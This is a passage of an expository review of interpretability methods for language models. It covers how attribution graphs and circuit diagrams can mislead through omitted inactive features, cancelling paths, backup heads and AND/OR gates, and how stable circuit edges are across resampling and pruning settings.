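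Inactive features are a problem because a model's answer can depend on a feature staying off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. When a prompt is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so by default the graph omits them and the arrows that would show their suppression. Someone making the closed-world assumption would conclude that recognising Jordan did nothing to prevent a refusal. The researchers found the missing features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". As with the manga drawing of a toilet without paper, readers can notice that something is missing only if they have a reason to expect it.

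Freezing attention also hides what influences where the model attends. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. A reader could easily conclude that "Aunt" had little to do with the answer. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

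Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one test, the model refused a request, written with scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. An error node at least marks where information is missing, like a sign for "unknown", while the other blanks in the graph have no such sign.

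### Two strong paths that add up to nothing

The arrows that do appear can also mislead. If feature A promotes B and B promotes Z, A doesn't necessarily promote Z, because it may also act on Z by another path. Yet a chain of arrows from A to B to Z seems to offer that conclusion as a free ride, like the row of letters for people on a bench.

Suppose A is active at strength 1, and Z is the score of a possible next token. Each unit of A adds 0.8 to feature B and 0.8 to feature C. Each unit of B adds 0.5 to Z, and each unit of C subtracts 0.5. The effects of A on Z are then:

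- through B: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- through C: 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4
- in total: 0

If we switched A off, Z would stay the same. A reader who follows only the path through B will conclude that A raises the score, and one who follows only the path through C will conclude that A lowers it. The full graph has enough information to avoid both mistakes, but the reader can't see the conclusion directly and has to find every path from A to Z and add up the products.

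Pruning keeps these paths because it ignores whether an edge is positive or negative. It takes the size of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Suppose a fourth feature, D, adds 0.2 to Z. The edges into Z then have sizes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which already add up to 1. B and C get all their input from A, so A's calculated influence on Z is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, compared with 0.2 for D. But A's two contributions cancel, so Z's whole score comes from D.

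The cutoff can make this worse. The influences of A, B, C and D are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. The default rule keeps the highest-ranked nodes while their running total is at most 80 percent of this, or 1.44. A and B total 1.2, and adding C would make it 1.6. If B is ranked ahead of C, the pruned graph contains only A → B → Z and omits the path that cancels it. In a real graph with hundreds of nodes, the cutoff would rarely fall between two such features.

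Ameisen and colleagues provide some evidence on how often large influence scores are misleading. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the features downstream changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large score but no measurable effect, so complete cancellation seems uncommon. Partial cancellation may be more common, since Arora and colleagues often found features that responded to similar inputs but pushed the output in opposite directions.

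The best check is to change A in the original model and see what happens to Z. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these experiments are almost certain to confirm direct arrows, because they use the same fixed weights as the graph. They are informative about whether the effects further along the path also occur.

### A feature that matters in two prompts out of three

To compare ways of showing context, suppose a model has a feature F that responds to words meaning "small" and an output feature Z that promotes words meaning "large". A single attention head carries F's effect to the end of the prompt. The strength of the edge from F to Z is F's activity times a fixed weight (set to 1 here) times the share of the head's attention that goes to the word for "small". The numbers in this example are invented.

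| Prompt | Activity of F | Attention | Edge from F to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of "small" is | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Le contraire de "petit" est | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Another word for "small" is | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The simplest method is to draw three graphs side by side, much as Euler drew three diagrams for one pair of premises. The arrow from F to Z appears in the first two graphs, but pruning probably removes it from the third. A reader can see that the prompts differ in some way, but can't tell how. From the third graph alone, the reader also can't tell whether the arrow is missing because F was inactive or because its effect was small.

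With many prompts, researchers have to summarise the graphs and decide how to treat features or arrows that are missing from some of them. When Arora and colleagues calculate how similar two features are, they average only over prompts in which both survived pruning, because they regard a pruned feature as "unobserved". Applying this rule to the arrow from F to Z leaves out the third prompt and gives an average of 0.55, while counting the missing arrow as zero gives 0.37. The first average doesn't show that F didn't matter in one of the prompts, and the second could equally describe a feature with a moderate effect in all of them.

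*Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses two summary scores to separate these cases. It collects a feature's scores over several phrasings of the same fact and combines them with a formula called a power mean:

score = ((x₁^ρ + … + x_m^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = ½ the result is called "breadth", which is higher for features that recur across phrasings. With ρ = 2 it is called "peak", which is higher for features with a strong effect on any one phrasing. F's three edges give a breadth of 0.29 and a peak of 0.45, whereas a feature with a steady effect of 0.37 would score 0.37 on both. The gap between F's scores shows that its effect is uneven, but not which prompts it depends on. The method also discards any feature that moves in one direction on some phrasings and in the opposite direction on others. This reduces noise, but it could remove features whose role really depends on context.

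Another option is to plot a feature's contribution against the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues did this with about 150 wordings of a prompt that led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medical advice between 0 and 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the wording. One group of features, which responded to the word "pills", contributed more in wordings that produced harmful advice less often (a correlation of −0.70). Switching this group off on the original prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from 28 to 88 percent. A graph for one prompt would not show how the group's contribution varies with the wording, or that switching the group off changes the model's answers.

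### How much circuits share across prompts

A single graph could stand for many prompts if they all used nearly the same circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the circuit to be the 10 percent of the model's parts that mattered most. They then measured what share of each circuit consisted of parts found in the circuits of at least half the examples.

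| | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a circuit that recurs | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from switching off a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The large parts recur, but mostly because the model uses them for everything. Switching off the circuit for one task hurt other tasks about as much. The neurons were much more specific to a task, but most of them changed from one example to the next. The researchers also tested sparse features in Gemma-2-2B, which are closer to the nodes of an attribution graph, and these recurred only slightly more than neurons did. Li and Subramani ask whether researchers should think of a circuit as "soft" or "fuzzy", varying with the input, rather than fixed. If the result also holds for the features in attribution graphs, the details of a graph for one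 prompt will often not apply to the next prompt.

Other 2026 studies find more in common. Palit and colleagues report that their graphs differ at the edges but share a core of features. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) searches for important attention heads both across mixed types of relation and separately on each subtype. Of the 80 heads found by the mixed search, 75 also turned up in at least one separate search. The 80 heads that turned up most often in the separate searches scored 1.35 on the study's measure of recovered effect, close to the 1.46 for the mixed search, while rarely found heads scored 0.08. These studies don't necessarily conflict with Li and Subramani's results, since they compare different parts of the model and a shared core can coexist with a large part that varies.

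A part that recurs may still be doing something different. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where the model must name the recipient of an object, then grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" should end with "Mary". In the small model GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more groups, which followed the wording.

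One attention head in GPT-2 helped produce the name in both groups but received different information in each. If the recipient came second in the opening pair of names, the head relied on a signal the researchers' software labeled "second item in a parallel pair". If the recipient came first, it used more general cues about sentence structure. A merged graph would show arrows for both signals going into the same head, so a reader might think the model uses both at once.

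Franco and colleagues instead choose one typical circuit to represent each group. This is a reasonable compromise between a graph for every prompt and a single graph for all of them. In the invented example, the two "opposite" prompts would share one graph and the third would get its own. But the prompts within a group still differ, and a typical circuit leaves those differences out.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

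Another approach is to ignore individual prompts and study how the features are connected. In the replacement model, each feature has fixed weights for reading from a layer and writing to later ones. Multiplying one feature's write weights by another's read weights gives a *virtual weight* that is the same for every prompt. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the fixed weights of such replacement models to identify circuits in models that process images.

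Virtual weights would not capture F's effect, because they cover only direct connections and F acts through attention. They also include many connections that the model never uses. Because millions of features write to the same shared space, two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active on the same text.

Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting each weight for how often the two features are active together. If V is the virtual weight from feature *i* to feature *j*, and E means the average over a large set of texts, the adjusted weight is

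V × E[a(i) × a(j)] / E[a(j)]

*Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the result depends on the choice of texts. Suppose the target is active on three prompts and the source on two of them, always at strength 1. The adjusted weight is then two-thirds of V. If we add 100 prompts on which only the target is active, it falls to 2/103 of V, although the model hasn't changed. The adjustment also handles suppression badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero and a global graph built this way would have no arrow between them.

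Global weights work better within a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues studied 10,000 addition problems and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features for "say a number ending in 5" received input from features for adding 6 and 9 and for adding 7 and 8. This graph covers many sums, but only because the researchers restricted the context to addition.

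### Why attention moved

In the invented example, F is equally active on all three prompts, but its effect varies because the attention pattern changes. A method that explains attention could therefore show what determines whether F matters. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. For each edge, they first calculate how much each attention head contributed, then examine why that head attended to the positions it did.

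An attention head gives each earlier position a score by combining what is active there with what is active at the current position. If we describe both positions as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. The researchers can rank these pairs by size to see which ones made the head attend to a position.

They applied this to the French prompt in the table, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand". The edges from "small" to "large" ran through a limited set of heads. One pair they noted combined a feature for "opposite" at the current position with a feature for adjectives at the earlier one. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model less likely to predict the French for "large" and made it begin predicting synonyms of "petit".

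The method explains a position's score, but the attention that position gets also depends on the scores of the other positions. A head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, so if there are only two positions, one with a score of 4 gets about 60 percent of the attention when the other has 3.6, but only about 5 percent when the other has 7. To explain why the head gave little attention to "small" in the third prompt, we may need to know what raised the scores of other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, but still have to look for important suppressing effects by hand. They also used a different kind of feature to make it practical to calculate each head's contribution, so effects through the MLPs are no longer exactly linear.

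### Putting a switch on the arrow

Attention works much like the gates that Minka and Winn draw in causal graphs, except that it can also be partly on. A single drawing could therefore cover all three prompts if we keep the arrow from F to Z and attach a switch labelled "when 'opposite' is active at the end of the prompt". This would show both that F can promote "large" and when it does so, which none of the three separate graphs shows.

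Three prompts are not enough to justify this label, because other labels fit them equally well. F might work whenever the prompt doesn't contain "another", or whenever "of" or "de" comes before the quoted word. We could test the proposed switch by suppressing "opposite" in the first two prompts, which should remove F's effect, and by activating it in the third, which should produce one. Kamath and colleagues ran the first kind of test on the French prompt. They also ran a test similar to the second on a multiple-choice question, activating "correct answer" features on wrong options to see how the model's choice changed.

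We would also need to test F on more varied prompts, such as ones that use the word "antonym" or ask for a contrast without naming it. If F promotes "large" there while "opposite" is inactive, then "only when" is wrong and the switch needs another condition.

Labelling every arrow this way would be impractical because a pruned graph can still have tens of thousands of them. Even one accurate label could be long, since Kamath and colleagues often found several pairs of features contributing to the same head's attention. It makes more sense to label the few arrows that a researcher's explanation depends on and mark the rest as tested on one prompt only.

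## Circuits with backup paths: telling "and" from "or"

Two arrows into one node of a circuit graph, as in a causal graph, don't show whether the node needs both sources, either will do, or their effects add up. Suppose a feature turns on when its total input passes 1. If two sources contribute 0.6 each, the feature needs both, but if they contribute 1.2 each, one is enough. In both cases each source supplies half the input, so the two graphs look the same once researchers rescale the edges to show shares of the total.

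Someone who knows the rule can write it on the graph, but researchers studying a neural network have to find it by experiment. The obvious experiment is to switch off one part at a time. If another part can take over, the network's output doesn't change, and the first part seems not to matter.

### Noising and denoising

Much of the research on this problem uses the task from Franco and colleagues' study, naming the recipient in a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers call it *indirect object identification* (IOI). They compare this clean prompt with a corrupted one in which, for example, Alice gives the drink. They then run the model on one prompt while replacing the activity of some part with its activity from the other run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two versions of this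 test:

- *Noising* puts corrupted activity into a clean run. If the model loses the right answer, it needed that part.
- *Denoising* puts clean activity into a corrupted run. If the right answer comes back, that part was enough to restore it.

The table shows how strongly a node C responds to two sources, A and B, under each rule.

| A | B | A and B | A or B | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
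| Clean | Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising one source moves us from the top row to a middle row. This changes C under "and" and under addition but not under "or", so noising one source at a time misses both sources of an "or". Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one source. This changes C under "or" and under addition but not under "and", so denoising one source at a time misses both sources of an "and". Neither test is enough to identify the rule alone, but together they distinguish all three.

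### Sorting the edges of a circuit

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this into a method for sorting edges. They define three kinds of gate, each made up of a receiving node and its sources:

- In an *AND gate*, the receiver affects the output only if all its sources are in place.
- In an *OR gate*, the receiver keeps its effect as long as at least one source is in place.
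- In an *ADDER gate*, each source contributes separately, so removing any one of them weakens the receiver's effect.

Simple network arithmetic can produce all three. Suppose two attention heads each output 1 when on and 0 when off, and a unit receives their sum, x. Networks often use the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. ReLU(x − 1) gives 1 only when both heads are on, so it is an AND gate. 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives 1 when at least one head is on, so it is an OR gate. ReLU(x) adds the inputs.

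Chen and colleagues' first corollary generalises the table above. Noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore build one circuit with each test and compare the two. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. This takes at most about twice as long as building one circuit.

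### How a small circuit loses the alternative

Their second corollary concerns two standards for judging circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out both, along with a detailed circuit for the IOI task. A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task about as well as the whole model when researchers knock out everything else. It is *complete* if it contains all the parts the model uses for the task. To test completeness, Chen and colleagues remove the circuit. If the rest of the model still does the task well, the circuit must have left something out.

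According to the corollary, the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, because removing one edge disables the gate.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy circuit of six edges. Node B₁ needs both A₁ and A₂, node B₂ needs either A₃ or A₄, and the output C adds B₁ and B₂. The smallest faithful circuit leaves out the arrow from A₃ or the one from A₄. If it keeps the arrow from A₃, readers see only that arrow into B₂ and will probably conclude that B₂ depends on A₃. But if they switch off A₃ in the full model, A₄ keeps B₂ active. A plain causal graph would at least show both arrows.

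There are two equally small faithful versions of this circuit. A circuit with ten such OR gates would have 2^10 = 1,024. Which one researchers get depends on their search method, and Chen and colleagues compared three:

- *ACDC* tests edges in turn and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. If it tests A₃ first, it removes that edge, and A₄ then becomes essential. In the opposite order, it keeps A₃.
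- *EdgePruning* learns which edges to keep, and its choice depends on the values it starts from.
- *EAP* estimates the effect of each edge with all the others in place. Neither A₃ nor A₄ seems to matter, so it misses both.

To see how much the results vary, the researchers built 30 circuits with each method from different random starting points and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges built with EdgePruning, pairs found by noising alone differed on 89.6 more edges than pairs found with both tests. The figure was 21.8 for ACDC and only 4.7 for EAP, as we would expect of a method that consistently misses both alternatives.

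The next table shows how often GPT-2 still gave the right name after the researchers removed a 1,000-edge circuit. A lower figure means the circuit was more complete.

| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| EdgePruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Denoising alone did nearly as well here as using both tests, but its circuits were less faithful. Circuits found with both tests were about as faithful as those found by noising, and more complete on two other tasks: continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and continuing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

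This matters when removing a behaviour from a model. In what they call a toy experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for the circuit behind a model's harmful answers to a set of questions and removed it. The model's accuracy at reproducing those answers fell from 92.7 percent to 29.2 percent with EAP, 31.4 percent with EdgePruning and 13.2 percent with their combined method.

Parts that a faithful circuit omits may also affect the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) restored some of the attention heads missing from Wang and colleagues' circuit and found that the circuit then reproduced more of the model's exact wrong answers.

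### The gates in GPT-2

To check their sorting, Chen and colleagues removed one or both edges from each kind of gate in GPT-2 during the IOI task. They measured the gate's effect on the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Sources left in place | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| First only | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
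| Second only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures follow the three rules closely. Some of this agreement was guaranteed because the researchers sorted the edges with the same kind of test. The roles of the parts provide more independent evidence. When Chen and colleagues matched the edges to the jobs Wang and colleagues had identified, AND gates mostly combined heads with different jobs, and OR gates mostly combined heads with the same job. For example, several heads that detect the repetition of "John" feed into a head that steers attention away from that name. Heads that do the same job could plausibly substitute for each other. This comparison covers only one task in one small model.

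ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output in all three tasks, while AND and OR gates had similar, smaller effects. How common each kind is remains less clear, because the counts depend partly on the search method. In IOI circuits of 1,000 edges from the same model, EdgePruning found 605 ADDER edges, with 222 and 173 of the other two kinds, while ACDC found between 259 and 429 of each kind. EdgePruning evaluates each edge separately, which puts AND and OR edges at a disadvantage because they share the effect of their gate.

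### Backups that wait

Researchers knew about backup parts before anyone sorted edges into gates. Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and others that did the copying when the researchers knocked out those three. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported similar self-repair when models recall facts, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect self-repair in models of various sizes and families.

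*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in GPT-2. Normally, the model scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John". Removing the three main heads reduces this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads increase their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such backups as OR gates, but *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes two cases. In the example of the broken window, Billy and Suzy may both throw, which the paper calls *overdetermination*, or Suzy may throw only if Billy misses, which it calls *preemption*. It counts backup heads as preemption. The truth table for "or" describes overdetermination, where both sources carry a signal in the clean run. A completely dormant backup has no signal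 in that run, so noising has nothing to remove, denoising has nothing useful to copy, and both tests could miss it. The backups in GPT-2 are partly active from the start, which makes them easier to find.

Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single parts in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They instead measure the effect of removing each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup head above another head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the top eight heads to the main circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. Researchers must already know the main heads to use the method, so it can extend a circuit but not find one from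 scratch.

Searching for a backup circuit doesn't always turn one up. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched again with the same method. It found no compact replacement in any of the models, though it doesn't rule out one spread across many edges.

### Degrees of "and" and "or"

The gates treat each source as on or off, but activity in a real network varies by degree. Removing GPT-2's three main heads reduces the lead for "Mary" by about 11 percent. Researchers who ignore changes below 15 percent would conclude that the model doesn't need these heads, while those who use a 5 percent cutoff would conclude that it does.

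Noising also misstates how much each source contributes. In the table of effects above, removing one source from the AND gate has an effect of 0.46 or 0.48. These add up to 0.94, although the gate's whole effect is only 0.50. Removing one source from the OR gate has an effect of 0.01, so its two sources seem to account for only 0.02 of the gate's 0.28. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard measure mixes a part's own effect with its interactions with other parts. In the IOI circuit, parts whose importance depends on other parts therefore seem either more important than they are or not important at all.

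*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) replaces the three categories with three amounts. A source's *unique* share is the least it adds in any context. Its *redundant* share is what it adds alone minus that minimum, and its *synergistic* share is the most it adds in any context minus what it adds alone. We can apply the same subtractions to the first source of each of Chen and colleagues' gates.

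| Gate | Adds alone | Adds when the other is present | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.44 |
| OR | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0 |

The gates come out as near-pure cases, and a source that partly needs another and partly duplicates it would fall somewhere in between.

Each added source doubles the number of contexts. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the IOI task. Doing the same for all 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit would take about 67 million combinations. Chen and colleagues' method needs far fewer tests because it changes one edge at a time, but it can miss rules that involve several sources. Suppose a node turns on when at least two of its three sources are on. Noising one source leaves two on, so the node stays on, and denoising one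 source isn't enough to turn it on. Neither test finds any of the three edges. If the rule is instead "one or the other but not both", changing either source changes the node in both tests, so the method would wrongly label both edges as ADDER. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't identify this rule.

Their sorting also depends on running the two tests at matching strength. Suppose the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit only 60. At least 40 edges will then appear only in the noising circuit and count as AND edges, regardless of how the model works. Chen and colleagues found that circuits of about equal size gave the fewest apparent errors. But circuits of exactly equal size always yield equal numbers of AND and OR edges, so that balance partly reflects the choice of sizes.

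Even the direction of an interaction is easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features from a biology model three at a time. In 94.1 percent of 5,000 cases, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper takes this as evidence of redundancy and against gates that need several features at once. By the truth table, however, AND gates produce this result, because once one input is gone, removing a second does no further damage. With OR gates, as with the backups in GPT-2, the combined effect is larger than the sum.

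### Drawing the alternatives

Chen and colleagues write the gate names beside the arrows in their toy circuit. For GPT-2, they draw separate graphs for AND, OR and ADDER edges. These graphs keep the alternatives, but readers have to combine all three to see everything that affects a node. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* puts everything in one graph and marks preemption with red edges.

Another option is to join the arrows of an OR gate with an arc, much like Peirce's line for "or". This is compact but works only if one rule covers all the joined arrows. If a node needs either A₃ or both A₁ and A₂, small gate symbols are clearer. Arrows from A₁ and A₂ lead into an "and" symbol, and arrows from that symbol and from A₃ lead into an "or" symbol in front of the node. Epidemiologists similarly add extra nodes for combinations of causes.

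Either notation works only if pruning keeps or drops all of a gate's arrows together. If an OR gate has too many sources to draw, the graph could show one arrow marked "1 of 8 alternatives". For graded cases, each arrow could show how much its source adds alone and how much it adds when the others are present, so the arrow from the first source of the OR gate above would read "0.27 / 0.01". A dashed arrow could mark a backup that becomes active only when another part fails.

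Researchers can also draw a grid with a row and a column for each part, and colour each cell to show how that pair interacts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) includes such grids for attention heads in the model Gemma 3 4B. These grids can display thousands of pairs, but they don't show the path from input to output. Each cell covers only two heads, so the grids also can't express a rule about three heads together.

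There appears to be no published test of whether readers understand any of these drawings, and Chen and colleagues' study involved no human participants. A simple test would be to show people the toy circuit in several notations and ask what happens to B₂ when A₃ is switched off, and then when A₄ is switched off too. People did poorly with Venn diagrams in Blake and colleagues' experiments, so adding the missing "or" may not be enough to make the drawings clear.

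## Uncertain circuit edges: measuring and drawing doubt

Every arrow in a circuit graph is an estimate. Researchers calculate it from a limited set of prompts, with settings they choose, and often from a simplified copy of the model. They usually draw the same solid line whether the evidence is strong or weak. A reader could doubt an arrow for several reasons, and each requires a different check.

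| Question about an edge | How researchers can check |
|---|---|
| Would it appear with another sample of similar prompts? | Repeat the search on resampled prompts |
| Would it appear if the prompts had other wording? | Repeat the search on paraphrases |
| Would it appear with other settings? | Change the pruning thresholds or the method of estimation |
| How strong is it, and how much does its strength vary? | Measure its effect on each prompt |
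| Does the original model work this way? | Change the source in the original model and measure the target |

The same edge can seem certain on some of these questions and uncertain on others. Suppose an edge's effect averages 0.50, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.50 from prompt to prompt. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.50 / √100 = 0.05, so researchers know the average effect fairly well. But if they keep only edges that score above 0.50, they will keep this one in about half of all samples. They would keep an edge with an average and a standard deviation of 2 in practically every sample, although its effect varies four times as much from prompt to prompt.

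### Repeating the search

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the search for a circuit as estimating averages from a sample. An edge's score on one prompt is the change in the output when researchers apply the noising test to that edge. They average each edge's scores over a dataset and use the averages to select the circuit.

When Méloux and colleagues calculated these scores exactly in GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its average. When they estimated the scores with EAP, which is faster, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. So the model relies on an edge more for some prompts than for others, and the estimation method adds noise to the scores.

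The researchers then measured how much whole circuits changed. They used GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, continuing a date with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They repeated the search, using a refined version of EAP, after three kinds of change:

- *Resampling:* They made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this the bootstrap.
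- *New data:* They used new datasets of the same general kind.
- *Paraphrasing:* They reworded the prompts, except in the verb task, where the prompts were too simple.

They measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits.

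| Task and model | Resampling | New data | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama (instructions) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama (instructions) | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama (instructions) | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

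For the five rows with all three figures, the average overlap is 0.43 for resampling, 0.75 for new data and 0.80 for paraphrasing. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.43 means they share about 60 percent of their edges.

Resampling changed the circuits most, which is odd because a resampled dataset should generally vary about as much as a fresh one of the same size. The gap may therefore come from another difference between the datasets, such as their size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is stable under changes of wording even though individual edges fluctuate.

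The circuits were also very small. The perfect agreement for GPT-2 on verbs probably means little, because the researchers' other results for this task show a circuit of one edge. In a circuit of six edges, replacing one reduces the overlap to 5/7, or 0.71.

Changing the method could have an even larger effect. The researchers tested seven variants of the method on the instruction-trained Llama, changing how they estimated and averaged the scores and what they substituted for an edge's normal activity. On the later-year task, six of the seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 19 or 20 percent of prompts. Yet five of these six had an overlap of only 0.09 to 0.57 with the median circuit, so circuits that performed about equally well would have looked quite different when drawn.

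But some of these circuits described the model poorly. On IOI, all seven disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts. The figure was 69 percent for all five variants that used activity from corrupted prompts, whether the circuit had 3 edges or 12, so the choice of edges seems to have made little difference. The instability of such circuits is weak evidence of how stable a good one would be. GPT-2's IOI circuits are a better guide, since they disagreed with the model on only 11 percent of prompts. Their overlap under resampling was 0.67, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 80 percent of their edges.

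Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap under resampling and how much the circuit's error varies. They acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally, so it could miss a stable core of strong edges when weak edges appear in only some resamples.

### Counting how often an edge survives pruning

Attribution graphs depend on settings too, because researchers choose how heavily to prune them. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes pruning the same graph with several settings and counting how often each edge survives. With B settings, the *stability score* of an edge e is

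s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the *consensus* circuit, and edges that appear in at least one graph form the *union*. Parekh tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The main example used three settings. In each setting below, the first number is the share of influence that the kept nodes must cover, and the second is the share that the kept edges must cover.

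| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 0.6 and 0.95 | 625 | 0.78 |
| Setting 0.8 and 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Setting 0.9 and 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Union | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Consensus | 625 | 0.78 |
| The 625 most influential edges of the union | 625 | 0.73 |

Parekh presents the consensus as about 40 times smaller than the union, with comparable influence, and as better than the equal-sized baseline in the last row. However, the consensus has the same influence as the smallest single graph and the same number of edges, 625. Every consensus edge belongs to that graph by definition, so the two must be identical.

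The union must likewise be the largest graph. The overlaps between the three graphs confirm that each lies inside the next. If one graph lies inside another, their overlap is the smaller graph's size divided by the larger's. That gives 625/25,478 = 0.025, 625/6,917 = 0.09 and 6,917/25,478 = 0.27, with an average of 0.13. Parekh reports overlaps from 0.025 to 0.27, with the same average.

The tightest setting alone would therefore have produced the same circuit. The lead of 0.78 over 0.73 shows that ordinary pruning did better than a simple ranking of edges, but it is not evidence for taking a consensus. Parekh also finds that the consensus retains at least as much influence as the weakest single graph on all 20 prompts tested, but this must be true whenever the two graphs are identical.

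When the graphs are nested, the score still shows the tightest setting at which each edge is kept, so one drawing can replace three. The score is mostly a rough ranking of edges by influence. Edges in all three graphs had about 70 times the average influence of edges in only one.

The score also depends on which settings the researcher includes. An edge that survives only the two looser of three settings scores 2/3. If we add seven even looser settings and the graphs remain nested, its score rises to 9/10 although the edge hasn't changed, so we shouldn't read the score as the probability that an edge is real.

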